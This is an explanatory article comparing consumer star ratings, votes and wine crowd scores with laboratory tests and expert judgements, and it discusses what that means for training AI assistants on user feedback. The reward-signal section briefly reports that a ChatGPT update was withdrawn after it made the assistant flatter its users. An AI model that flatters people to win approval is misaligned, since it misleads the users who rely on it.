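# How well consumer star ratings and community votes track independently measured quality, and what that implies for training AI assistants on user feedback

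## What ratings measure and how they can be checked

A star rating is a mark, usually from one to five, that a customer gives to a product or service. Websites show the average of these marks to other customers. Many sites also collect approval in other forms, such as an upvote on an answer, a tick beside the answer a questioner accepted, or a thumbs-up under an AI assistant's reply. The term "user approval" covers all of these favourable marks, which shoppers, readers and software companies commonly take as a sign of quality.

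If one kettle has 4.6 stars and another has 4.3, more ratings of the same kind cannot show whether the first is better. That requires an independent quality measure, meaning one that does not depend on the ratings being checked, such as a laboratory test, a later outcome or an audit of a program's code. Researchers have compared ratings with such measures for household goods, wines, teachers, hospitals and programming advice. Their results differ considerably, partly because of how ratings come about.

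### From the purchase to the displayed average

A woman shopping online for a vacuum cleaner sees a model's brand, price and current average rating, and these help persuade her to buy it. People who dislike the brand buy something else and will probably never rate this model. This is one form of selection bias, the distortion that arises because people who rate a product differ from those who do not. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of what happens when platforms prompt customers for reviews, summarises earlier research which found that early buyers differ from later ones and that earlier reviews influence who buys and reviews next.

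She then uses the cleaner at home, usually with no rival model beside it, so she judges it against what she expected. Meister and Reinholtz (2022), in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, isolated this step in an experiment with paid online workers. The product they rated was a dull task, counting the zeros in ten grids of ones and zeros, and its two versions differed only in the bonus. The better version gave workers a 90% chance of 5 cents per correct grid and a 10% chance of 25 cents. The worse version gave them a 90% chance of 5 cents and a 10% chance of 4 cents. The better version could never pay less, and its expected bonus was 7 cents a grid against 4.9. Each worker was randomly assigned one version and gave it a star rating. The better version averaged 3.73 stars and the worse one 4.44. Most people in both groups earned the same 5 cents, which was disappointing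 when the alternative was 25 cents and good when it was 4.

The researchers then let new workers choose between the versions. Only 4.3% of those who saw just the pay picked the worse version, compared with 92.3% of those who saw just the stars. Among workers who saw both, 15.1% picked it, so the stars still drew some people away from the better deal. Meister and Reinholtz designed the bonuses to produce sharply different expectations, so an effect this large is unlikely for ordinary products such as kettles. They do cite a milder effect in a real market, where restaurants that raised their prices by 3% to 9% later received lower ratings on Yelp.

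Next, buyers decide whether to rate, and many never do. Köcher's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Reaching for the Stars*, discusses research in which very satisfied and very dissatisfied customers were the most likely to post. The usual result is many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. Asking for reviews helps somewhat. *Ask More, Hear Less* cites studies in which such requests brought in customers with moderate experiences and made the ratings more representative.

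A customer who does rate a product has to pick a number, and she can see what others picked. Herding is the effect of those visible ratings on her own. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) lists several studies that found it in product ratings. But not everyone follows the crowd. According to GfK MIR (2013), a marketing journal, people who post rarely tend to follow the prevailing opinion, while frequent posters are more negative and set themselves apart from it. Köcher adds that some raters exaggerate on purpose to pull the average toward their own view. Others rate the wrong product by accident, or give one star because the parcel came late. The form itself also affects ratings. In seven experiments described in IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, ratings differed depending on whether a site asked for one overall score or for separate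 scores on, for example, food, service and atmosphere.

Finally, the website averages the ratings. These may include fake reviews, which do not report a genuine, independent experience of the product. Some sellers pay for them to praise their own goods or run down a competitor's. The average also treats the steps between stars as equal, but stars are an ordered scale, and the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five. When most ratings are fives and the rest are ones, an average of 4.2 may describe almost nobody's experience.

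### Satisfaction, taste and performance

A vacuum cleaner's star rating mixes satisfaction, taste and performance. Satisfaction is how the buyer feels about the whole purchase, including the price and the delivery. Taste is a preference on which well-informed people can differ without anyone being wrong, as with a music album. Performance is how well the item does its job, on a scale where nearly everyone agrees which end is better. A vacuum cleaner performs better if it picks up more dust and breaks down less often.

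*Navigating by the stars*, by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), compared Amazon ratings with laboratory scores. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson raised the fair objection that ratings could be a good guide to satisfaction even if they are a poor guide to performance, and that a product's test results might not matter if its owners enjoy it. In their reply, *Star wars*, de Langhe and his co-authors maintained that performance does matter.

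The zero-counting experiment gives them some support, because its satisfaction ratings put the two versions of the task in the wrong order. Workers who each knew only one version had rated the better-paid version lower, but when Meister and Reinholtz had 100 workers do both and then choose one to repeat, 82 chose the better-paid version. So a shopper who cares only about her own satisfaction can still go wrong by comparing two averages, since most of the raters behind each average had not tried the other item.

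Matters of taste need different handling because a reader who dislikes a prize-winning novel has not made an error. A low correlation between readers' and critics' scores may mean only that the two groups want different things from a book. The cleanest tests of ratings therefore use goods whose quality depends mainly on performance.

### Qualities that stay hidden after use

Even an honest, careful rater can report only what she could notice. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, which a buyer can judge after consuming them. Credence goods are harder to judge, and the literature uses the term in two senses.

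In Dulleck and colleagues' sense of credence quality, the buyer can tell whether the result is good but not whether she needed what she got. Suppose a mechanic replaces three parts when one would have been enough, the car runs, and the driver is pleased. Her five-star review is accurate about the car but doesn't reflect the unnecessary repairs. Such waste may be common. The paper mentions a survey by the US Department of Transportation that put unnecessary repairs at more than half of the total. In the other sense, the quality is impractical for buyers to judge even after purchase. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, discusses pesticide residues and bacterial contamination, which ordinary shoppers can't realistically test for. "Credence quality" below has this second meaning.

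The crash safety of a child's car seat is a clear example of quality that most raters can't observe. Parents learn within a week whether the buckle sticks and whether the cover washes, and they rate the seat accordingly, but very few ever learn how it behaves in a collision. An independent laboratory crash-tested 34 infant seats for the American testing organisation Consumer Reports, and 13 earned the top grade, 16 the middle one and 5 the lowest. The seats cost between $55 and $440, and the more expensive ones were not safer, according to *13 Infant Car Seats Earn Best Rating in Consumer Reports Crash Tests*, an article on the motoring site Cars.com. Similarly, a programmer may upvote code that runs correctly without noticing that it contains a security hole.

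Adding more raters does not solve this problem. If parents know nothing about crash performance beyond what they infer from brand reputation or published tests, the average of ten thousand parents' ratings contains no other information about it.

### Independent measures and their weaknesses

Laboratory tests can measure some credence qualities, but every overall score involves judgement. Consumer Reports tests car seats by simulating a frontal impact at 35 miles per hour with child-sized dummies, having technicians install each seat in five types of vehicle, and assessing how easy the seat is to use. It gives the combined scores for fit and ease of use more weight than the crash result, reasoning that a badly installed seat protects poorly. This weighting is sensible, but a tester who put crash performance first would rank some seats differently, which would change how closely star ratings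 agree with "objective quality".

Expert judgement is the usual standard for wine, films and books, because no instrument can adequately measure their quality. But experts have their own tastes, disagree with each other, and often know the label or the director's name before they form an opinion.

Later outcomes, such as a used product's resale price, students' marks in a following course, and deaths among a hospital's patients, seem more reliable, but they all depend on things besides quality. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have more deaths while giving better care, so researchers have to adjust for the mix of patients, and the adjustment is never complete. Resale prices and star ratings both partly follow brand reputation, so they are less independent than they look.

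Security and accuracy audits, in which specialists read code or check answers against documentation, come closest to establishing whether an answer is right or wrong. They are slow, so auditors usually examine a sample. Auditors also look for particular kinds of fault, so an answer that passes a security audit may still be clumsy or badly explained.

### Correlation, pairwise agreement and standard error

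Two numbers describe how closely ratings follow an independent measure. The correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the two have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Pairwise agreement is the chance that the better-rated of two items is also better on the independent measure, and 50% is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose five invented vacuum cleaners average 4.6, 4.5, 4.3, 4.2 and 4.0 stars and score 62, 55, 71, 48 and 60 respectively in laboratory tests. In six of the ten possible pairs, the cleaner with more stars also has the higher laboratory score, so pairwise agreement is 60%. The correlation is only 0.11, partly because the cleaner with the best laboratory score ranks third by stars.

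With many items a formula connects the two numbers, provided that ratings and quality follow a bivariate normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and the relation between them is a straight line with random scatter):

pairwise agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from plotting the difference in two randomly chosen items' ratings against the difference in their quality, rescaled so that the cloud of possible points is circular. Pairs in which both differences are positive fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and pairs in which both are negative fill an equal wedge on the opposite side. Together the wedges take up 2 × (π/2 + arcsin(r)) of the full circle of 2π, which simplifies to the formula.

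| Correlation r | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.18 therefore gives about six more correct choices in a hundred than a coin toss. De Langhe told CU Boulder (2016), his university's news service, that the Amazon product with the higher rating has a 57% chance of also having the higher laboratory score, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.22. The conversion is approximate because real star ratings bunch near the top of the scale and are far from bell-shaped. It also averages over all pairs of products, and a gap of a full star will usually be a better guide than a gap of a tenth.

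Errors in the independent measure of quality also lower the measured agreement. If ratings tracked true quality perfectly but the laboratory score had a correlation of 0.8 with it, the measured agreement would be about 80%. Low agreement is therefore evidence against the ratings only to the extent that the laboratory score is accurate.

Chance also matters when few people have rated an item. The standard error of an average, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that all buyers would have given, equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is 1.2 stars, a plausible spread when fives and ones dominate, the standard error is 0.54 stars with 5 ratings, 0.12 with 100, and 0.04 with 1,000. Two kettles with true averages of 4.4 and 4.2 would be ranked in the right order only about 60% of the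 time if each had 5 ratings, and about 88% of the time if each had 100. De Langhe and colleagues found that many Amazon averages were based on too few ratings to be informative.

The standard error reflects only random scatter. If buyers rate an expensive brand generously because it is expensive, the average of ten thousand ratings will have a small standard error but still overstate the brand's quality.

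### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

The developer of an AI assistant can use approval ratings to train it. The company records a user's prompt, the assistant's reply and the user's thumbs up or down. It then trains a second program, a reward model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a neural network that turns a prompt and a reply into a single score. When the training data are thumbs, the score in effect predicts how likely a user is to approve. The company then trains the assistant to give replies that score higher, using the score as a reward signal. Each thumb rates one reply on its own, much as a star rating rates one product, but the developer needs to rank several possible replies to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested whether thumbs from separate conversations could support such a ranking. A reward model trained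 on direct comparisons between replies did better, but the gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. The test also used human preference as its measure, so it doesn't show whether the preferred replies were more accurate. Misleading stars lead a shopper to make a poor purchase, whereas a misleading reward signal changes the assistant for everyone who uses it, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant flatter its users.

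## Amazon star ratings compared with laboratory product tests

Smoke alarms, bike helmets and blood pressure monitors are good products for checking star ratings because their performance matters far more than taste. Marketing researchers call such product categories vertically differentiated. De Langhe and colleagues compared the average Amazon.com ratings of 1,272 products in 120 of these categories with their Consumer Reports scores. The averages drew on 344,157 ratings, according to The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why You Shouldn't Trust Those Product Reviews on Amazon*. That is about 270 per product, although many had far fewer.

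Test scores for sunblocks and air filters aren't on a common scale, so the researchers calculated the correlation between star ratings and test scores within each of 120 product categories. The average correlation was 0.18. In 34% of the categories it was negative, meaning that products with more stars tended to test worse.

They also ran regressions to estimate how test scores varied with average ratings, and Köcher lists the results in a later comparison. A product rated one standard deviation above its category's mean had an expected test score 0.16 standard deviations above the mean. When the researchers included price and estimated the effect of each variable with the other held fixed, the figure for ratings fell to 0.09, compared with 0.34 for price. A shopper choosing between two air filters by price alone would have picked the better one more often than a shopper choosing by stars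 alone.

Average ratings tracked test scores somewhat more closely when their standard error was small. Based on the published coefficients, the slope was about 0.22 for products whose standard error was one standard deviation below the category's mean, and about 0.10 for those one standard deviation above it. Even fairly precise averages therefore followed the test scores only loosely.

Consumer Reports could itself be wrong, so the team also compared the ratings with resale prices. De Langhe told CU Boulder that reliable, well-performing products keep more of their value, so ratings that reflected quality should rise with resale value. The ratings did not predict resale value. Consumer Reports scores did better, according to The Fiscal Times. Ratings and used prices both partly follow brand reputation, so some positive link was likely anyway, and its absence counts against the ratings.

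Among products with equal test scores, the more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher ratings. De Langhe and his co-authors concluded that marketing influences how people rate products, much as it influences what they buy.

### How much weight shoppers give the average

In further studies, de Langhe and his co-authors examined how people use the average rating, price, number of ratings and other cues to judge a product's quality and decide whether to buy it. People gave the average far more weight than price or the number of ratings, and they trusted an average from a handful of ratings about as much as one from a large sample. The researchers called this trust an "illusion of validity", psychologists' term for having much more confidence in a cue than its accuracy warrants.

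Shoppers do notice the number of reviews, though. Stanford News (2017) describes two experiments in which 138 adults chose between pairs of phone cases with nearly equal average ratings. One case in each pair had 125 more reviews, and people preferred it even when the extra reviews made it the worse choice. This can happen when both averages are low, because a low average from 150 reviews is stronger evidence of a bad case than the same average from 25, which may be partly due to chance. People seem to treat the number of reviews as a sign of popularity rather than of how reliable the average is.

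In the American data, products with more ratings did slightly better in laboratory tests than products with the same average star rating but fewer ratings, with a coefficient of 0.12. De Langhe and his co-authors suggested that better products sell more, or stay on sale longer, and so collect more ratings.

### The 2016 exchange

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three commentaries with the study. In one, Simonson doubted that tested performance matters to satisfied owners. He pointed out that only a small minority of buyers consult Consumer Reports, whereas reviews pass on other owners' experience and often improve a new buyer's estimate of quality. He also thought de Langhe and his co-authors had overstated their conclusions.

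Their reply that performance does matter is most convincing for products such as smoke alarms, because owners may never learn that their alarm responds late to smoke. Simonson's argument is stronger for headphones, because an owner who likes the sound has most of what she paid for.

In a 2014 book, Simonson and Emanuel Rosen argued that shoppers can learn from reviews a product's "absolute value", meaning what it is like to own. Meister and Reinholtz later pointed out that "absolute" can also mean "considered on its own, without comparison", and thought this sense fitted ratings better. In their view, a kettle's 4.6-star rating is reasonable evidence that it met its buyers' expectations, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a kettle rated 4.3.

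Simonson also questioned whether Consumer Reports' scores capture objective quality at all, citing an occasion when its methods came under severe criticism. According to Consumer Reports' *Buying Guide 2023*, the overall score combines performance tests with surveys of the organisation's members. If the 2016 scores did too, the surveys would probably have raised their correlation with Amazon averages rather than lowered it, because survey answers and star ratings both reflect owners' feelings about brands.

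Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, argued that a low correlation between star ratings and laboratory tests should be expected because buyers want different things and use ratings differently, ratings change over time, and the process that generates them is hard to model. They also questioned whether the low correlation matters, since shoppers consult several sources and make better decisions when those sources are less correlated with one another.

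De Langhe and his co-authors replied that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their goals. The study's main claim was that shoppers trust average ratings much more than they should. Specialists may well have expected a low correlation, but the shoppers in the experiments evidently did not.

The argument about uncorrelated sources holds only if each source is informative about quality. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and star ratings 0.3, and their errors are unrelated. The two then correlate at only 0.24 with each other. The best possible combination of them correlates at about 0.81 with true quality, hardly better than the test score alone. Ratings would add more if they covered things the laboratory doesn't measure, such as durability over several years or the manufacturer's customer service. We can't tell from the test scores whether they do. The resale prices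 were a partial check, because a reputation for breaking down should lower them, and the ratings also failed to predict those prices.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) points out that an average rating can combine quality that everyone values with features that suit only some buyers. In the paper's pre-registered experiment (the analysis was fixed in advance), ratings did not change buyers' average earnings when tastes differed, but they helped buyers choose when all of them valued the same things. The second result makes de Langhe's data harder to explain, because people shopping for smoke alarms and bike helmets have about as similar tastes as real buyers ever do. One likely explanation is that owners of real products often can't observe the quality that a laboratory measures.

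Kozinets, who studies consumers with qualitative methods, observed that the study covered only a small part of consumer experience, and de Langhe and his co-authors agreed. An Amazon page also has written reviews, where a buyer might learn that a vacuum cleaner got one star because the parcel arrived late. Meister and Reinholtz tested whether written reviews make up for misleading stars, using their zero-counting task, in which the worse-paid version had earned more stars. They asked 928 people which version they would choose, and showed some of them written reviews from earlier workers. Among those who saw stars, 73.0% chose the worse-paid version when they also saw the reviews, compared with 68.9% when they did not. The reviews improved the choices of people who saw the stars but not the pay, though most of them still chose the worse-paid version, and worsened the choices of people who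 saw both. The reviews described a dull ten-grid task and the choices were hypothetical, so written reviews of a real appliance may be more useful.

### The German replication

In their reply, de Langhe and his co-authors also complained that the critics had offered no evidence. Köcher and Sören Köcher, a colleague at TU Dortmund University, then tested some of the objections with data from Germany, where the consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest publishes laboratory grades for consumer goods. They took all its tests of consumer electronics from 2014 to 2017, which covered 2,473 products, and found 1,833 on Amazon's German site. Dropping products with fewer than five ratings and categories with fewer than three products left 1,322 products in 224 categories, with 239,906 ratings. They counted each test as its own category, so smartphones from a 2014 test were not compared with models from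 2017.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test scores | Consumer Reports | Stiftung Warentest |
| Average correlation within categories | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Categories with a negative correlation | 34% | 36.3% |
| Coefficient of average rating, price left out | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Coefficient of average rating, price included | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient of price | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Interaction of average rating and standard error | −0.06 | −0.01 |

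The result was nearly the same with a different tester, country and mix of products, so flaws peculiar to Consumer Reports can't explain the weak link between star ratings and test scores. But both organisations test in laboratories, so the replication doesn't rule out the possibility that laboratory tests in general overlook what owners care about.

Price alone explained 9.61% of the variation in German test scores, 21 times the 0.46% explained by average ratings. Shares of variance exaggerate the difference because they are squares. The coefficients, 0.31 for price and 0.08 for ratings, differ by a factor of four. Price predicts test scores better than stars do, but still poorly, since a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to a pairwise agreement of only about 60%.

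The German data did not reproduce the American finding that ratings predict quality better when their standard error is small. The estimated interaction was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.04), compared with an American interval of −0.12 to −0.01. The intervals overlap, so a small effect may exist in both countries. But if stars missed quality mainly because products had too few ratings, stars should have tracked quality clearly better where averages were precise.

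Winer and Fader's point about time had more support. The Köchers took 546 products from 29 categories that Stiftung Warentest had tested more than once, and measured each product's age from its Amazon launch date. The slope between ratings and test scores was 0.28 for products one standard deviation newer than average. For products one standard deviation older, Köcher gives 0.10, but this looks like a misprint because the regression coefficients imply 0.06, the midpoint of her confidence interval (−0.06 to 0.18). With either figure, the older products show no reliable link between ratings and test scores.

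Köcher suggests that early buyers know more about the product type and judge it better. Old ratings may also stay in the average after the market has moved on. A television that earned five stars against the rivals of 2013 may still have a high average in 2016, when a laboratory tests it beside newer sets. Köcher notes that a stricter test would follow the same products over time, using the date of each rating.

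The Köchers also used Amazon's bestseller ranks to see whether buyers care about tested performance. Among 1,220 products, test scores uniquely explained 6.60% of the variation in sales rank, price 3.34% and average ratings 2.22%. Buyers may infer some of a product's performance from its specifications, such as a vacuum cleaner's wattage. German manufacturers also often print a good Warentest grade on the box, so some buyers will have seen it. These results are somewhat at odds with de Langhe's experiments, where the average rating outweighed every other cue. Real shoppers have more information than the participants in an experiment, which may be why they rely less on star ratings.

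The link between test score and sales was about half as strong for products rated one standard deviation above their category's mean as for products rated one standard deviation below it. Sören Köcher concluded in TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?* that high average ratings obscure a product's actual quality to some extent. This conclusion infers causation from a correlation, but it is consistent with the zero-counting experiment, in which stars drew some people away from the better-paid task.

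The same article reports that the test winner was also the best-rated product on Amazon in only 69 of the 224 categories, or 31%. The categories averaged about six products, so a shopper picking at random would be expected to find the test winner in at least 38 of them, and in more if many categories held only three or four products. Choosing the top-rated product therefore beat chance by less than a factor of two.

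### Expectations, price and brand

An Amazon customer from Tennessee praised his Amana dishwasher for its "very good quality and performance". Consumer Reports had ranked the same model last of 207 machines, finding it very noisy and only fair at cleaning. In Nieman Reports' *Critical Condition*, Consumer Reports attributes the difference to the typical owner comparing a new dishwasher only with the one it replaces. Meister and Reinholtz call this basis for comparison a frame of reference, and their argument against comparing ratings depends on it.

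They illustrate the idea with a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. He asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is on a ten-point scale, and a separate group to rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. People who saw 9 probably compared it with other single digits, and people who saw 221 with other three-digit numbers. Neither group made a mistake, but comparing their averages would suggest that 9 is larger than 221.

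Real shoppers usually look at several products before they buy, which might give them a common standard for their ratings. The zero-counting experiment suggests that this helps little. When 329 workers saw what both versions paid and then chose one, those who chose the worse version still rated it higher (4.78 stars) than those who chose the better version rated theirs (3.91). Because these workers chose their own version, the comparison is less clean than the randomised one.

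Meister and Reinholtz (2022) also found that listings on the accommodation site Airbnb received lower ratings when guests expected more. Their paper, *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not*, uses more than 400,000 Airbnb observations and five laboratory studies. Airbnb gives a "Superhost" badge to hosts who provide better stays. In *Quality Certifications Influence User-Generated Ratings*, Meister and Reinholtz (2025) analysed over 1.5 million ratings and found that certifications of this kind lowered the ratings that followed, presumably because the badge raised guests' standards.

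Customers also differ in their standards. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes research in which more experienced consumers bought better products and judged them more strictly. A sophisticated camera bought mostly by keen photographers can therefore get a lower average rating than a simple one whose buyers are pleased that the pictures are sharp.

Price creates expectations too. CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* describes six studies that the marketing scholar Ying Zeng and her co-authors published in November 2025, using products such as power banks, projectors and maps. One group rated products they had used, and a separate group of prospective buyers interpreted the ratings. Raters judged expensive products more harshly. Unless the buyers consciously considered how price had affected the ratings, they underestimated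 the expensive products and in some cases thought the cheaper ones were better. In Zeng's view, a rating reflects quality relative to price, but buyers mistake it for quality alone.

Zeng's result appears to contradict that of de Langhe and colleagues, who found that expensive products had higher ratings than cheaper ones with equal test scores. The findings also differ on whether readers allow for price. An early version of de Langhe's Amazon study reported that consumers believe ratings reflect quality minus price, which is roughly the allowance that Zeng's readers failed to make.

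The two findings about raters can both be true, because one concerns price changes for a single product and the other concerns price differences between products. The Yelp restaurants whose ratings fell after a price rise were giving customers less for their money. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper on how firms use prices to influence their ratings, cites several studies in which lower prices improved ratings. More expensive vacuum cleaners, however, usually differ from cheaper ones in more than price. They may be quieter or better finished, which owners like but the test score barely counts.

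Even if raters ignored price, errors in the test score could produce de Langhe's pattern. Suppose true quality has a correlation of 0.8 with the test score, 0.5 with price and 0.3 with the average rating, and nothing else connects the three. Among products with the same test score, the more expensive ones will be slightly better on average, so owners will rate them higher. With these invented figures, a regression of ratings on test score and price gives price a coefficient of about 0.06. Part of the price effect in the Amazon data may therefore be real quality that the tests missed. The same argument applies to premium brands.

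Experiments also give limited support to the idea that a high price makes a product seem better in use. *Pricey therefore good?* reports six studies with 2,842 participants, in which higher prices consistently raised expectations but had no consistent effect on how people judged the product after trying it. Hotels may be different. In *Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?*, a study of a Japanese online travel agency, prices affected satisfaction by changing the quality guests expected, and getting a bargain was not in itself a main reason for a higher rating. The cause of the premium-brand advantage on Amazon therefore remains uncertain, though de Langhe has kept to his explanation, telling TED that brand reputation, packaging and price sway reviewers who may not realise it.

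### What an average correlation of 0.18 can show

The average correlation of 0.18 in each study has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the true averages probably lie between 0.12 and 0.24. A single category gives only a very rough estimate, but averaging across 120 or 224 categories cancels most of the error.

Small samples often produce negative correlations by chance, and the American categories held only about 11 products on average and the German ones about 6. If the true correlation were exactly 0.18 in every category and both measures followed a bivariate normal distribution, a category of 11 products would show a negative correlation about 29% of the time, one of 6 products about 35%, and one of 3 products 41%. The observed shares were 34% for the American categories and 36.3% for the German ones. Chance would therefore account for nearly all the negative German categories and most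 of the American ones, so the 34% is not a reliable estimate of the share of product types with misleading ratings, and the data can't show that ratings mislead for a particular type such as air filters.

Similar quality within a category also lowers a correlation. Testing organisations don't sample everything on sale, and they have little reason to buy dozens of unknown models that barely work. If r is the correlation across the whole market, and the tested products' quality varies only a fraction u as widely as the market's, the correlation among the tested products is

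ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 1/3, this gives 0.19. Stars could therefore be fairly good at separating decent kettles from bad ones across all of Amazon, with a pairwise agreement of about 67%, and still do little better than chance among the models that laboratories test. Neither study measured how widely quality varies outside its sample, so 1/3 is only an illustration.

Mistakes also matter less when products are similar in quality. Pairwise agreement counts a wrong choice between two nearly identical smoke alarms the same as a wrong choice between a good one and a dangerous one. Two products that score 71 and 72 may well swap places if the laboratory repeats the test, and a shopper who picks the 71 loses almost nothing. The average loss in quality from choosing the higher-rated product would be a better measure for shoppers, but neither a correlation nor a pairwise percentage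 provides it.

None of this justifies choosing between two reputable vacuum cleaners because one has 4.5 stars and the other 4.3, since the relevant figure for that choice is the within-category one.

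## Crowd scores and expert critics on wine, films and books

Researchers check crowd scores for wine, films and books against the opinions of critics, competition judges and prize juries. If the two disagree, the experts may be wrong, so it helps to know how consistently each expert rates the same item.

### The consistency of wine judges

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested how consistently judges score the same wine. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from a single bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year from 2005 to 2008. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they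 liked.

In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as a minimum standard for calling someone an expert. Weighted kappa measures how well two sets of scores agree beyond chance, counting large discrepancies more than small ones. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study and an earlier one met the standard.

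Wine competitions also disagree with each other. Hodgson (2009) analysed more than 4,000 wines from 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal, and 84% of those gold medallists won nothing in another competition. Wines that won gold in one competition were no more likely to win gold in another.

Many wines can win gold medals by luck alone. If every wine entered five competitions and had a 12% chance of gold in each, whatever its quality, about 47% would win at least one gold, which their makers could advertise. The organiser of a Los Angeles County competition dismissed Hodgson's findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. A fairer objection is that judges who taste 30 wines in a row may do worse than they would with a glass or two at dinner.

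Inconsistency in judges' scores limits how closely any crowd can match them, as inaccuracy in laboratory scores does. If a judge's two scores for the same wine correlate at 0.5, even a crowd that measured quality perfectly would correlate with one set of her scores at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. At that correlation, the crowd and the judge would agree on which of two wines is better 75% of the time.

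### Vivino users and professional critics

Apps and websites such as Vivino and CellarTracker publish amateur wine drinkers' scores. *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) compared Vivino averages with the scores of six individual critics and two publications, *Decanter* and the *Wine Advocate*, for 371 red Bordeaux wines from the 2004 to 2016 vintages. The professionals had scored the wines at trade tastings of barrel samples, when the wines were six to eight months old.

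The correlation between Vivino averages and individual professionals' scores averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.16 for *Decanter* to 0.50 for the *Wine Advocate*. The professionals agreed better with one another, with correlations between pairs of them averaging about 0.57 and ranging from 0.25 to 0.78. By the formula given earlier, two professionals would put about 69 of every 100 pairs of wines in the same order, while a professional and the Vivino crowd would do so for about 63.

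These figures also give a rough estimate of how well the crowd tracks the professionals' shared opinion. Suppose each professional's score is that shared opinion plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.57 between professionals then implies that each correlates with the shared opinion at about 0.75, the square root of 0.57. Dividing 0.40 by 0.75 gives Vivino's correlation with the shared opinion, 0.53. By this estimate, one professional follows the shared opinion more closely than a Vivino average does, although the median Vivino average pools 73 ratings.

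However, the professionals' shared opinion may not match the wine's quality. They all tasted very young wine from the barrel, whereas Vivino users reviewed theirs about seven years after the harvest on average, so some of the disagreement between the two groups may reflect how the wine had changed.

Kopsacheilis and his co-authors therefore added the weather as a measure independent of both groups. Warm growing seasons generally improve Bordeaux grapes, and rain in August harms them. Both groups' ratings followed this pattern. Around the average temperature, one extra degree Celsius from April to August went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in Vivino ratings and 0.83 in professional ratings. The weather and a time trend explained about 40% of the variation between vintages of the same wine in Vivino ratings, and a little over 60% in professional ratings.

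This is weaker evidence for the professionals than it seems. Every wine in a vintage had the same weather, so the data cover only 13 years from which to estimate five weather terms and a trend. Critics also know which summers were bad before they taste. A critic who marked down every 2013 wine because of the vintage's reputation would appear to be detecting the effect of rain on the grapes.

Critics and Vivino users also seem to have been judging different things. In all 13 vintages, Vivino ratings were higher for bottles that people drank later. Red Bordeaux is rich in tannins, which can make it taste harsh when young. Critics appear to allow for this, since a separate analysis cited by Kopsacheilis and colleagues found that critics' later revisions of their early scores averaged zero or slightly below. An amateur who gives a low rating to a bottle opened too soon is describing accurately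 how it tastes that evening, but the rating reveals little about how it will taste in ten years. The researchers suggest using critics' scores for wine to keep and Vivino scores for wine to drink now. People who keep a bottle for ten years may also like Bordeaux more than those who open it at once, which could explain part of the rise in ratings with age.

### Blind tastings and price

Vivino users can see the label and often know the price, and either may affect their enjoyment. In a brain-imaging experiment by Plassmann and colleagues, people found the same wine more pleasant when they believed it cost more. Blind tastings remove this influence. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters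 nor the servers knew anything about a wine except its colour. The tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great before discussing it.

People without wine training liked more expensive wines slightly less. The model predicts that they would rate a wine costing ten times as much about four points lower on a 100-point scale. For the roughly 12% of tasters with some training, such as a sommelier course, it predicts a rating about seven points higher, though this result is uncertain (p = 0.095). Price explained very little of the variation in ratings in either group, and the whole model accounted for about 0.5% of it.

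The study provides better evidence about cheap wine than about fine wine. When the researchers dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample, the remaining prices ran only from $6 to $15, so only a small part of the data can show whether untrained people would enjoy a $100 bottle more than a $10 one.

Other experiments tested whether people can taste the difference at all. Goldstein and his co-authors describe tests by Roman Weil, who gave tasters three glasses, two of them containing the same wine, and asked them to pick the different one. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. Tasters were right 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% when one was a producer's reserve bottling and the other its regular wine. The wines in each test differed about tenfold in price. Only about half of the tasters who answered correctly preferred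 the supposedly better wine.

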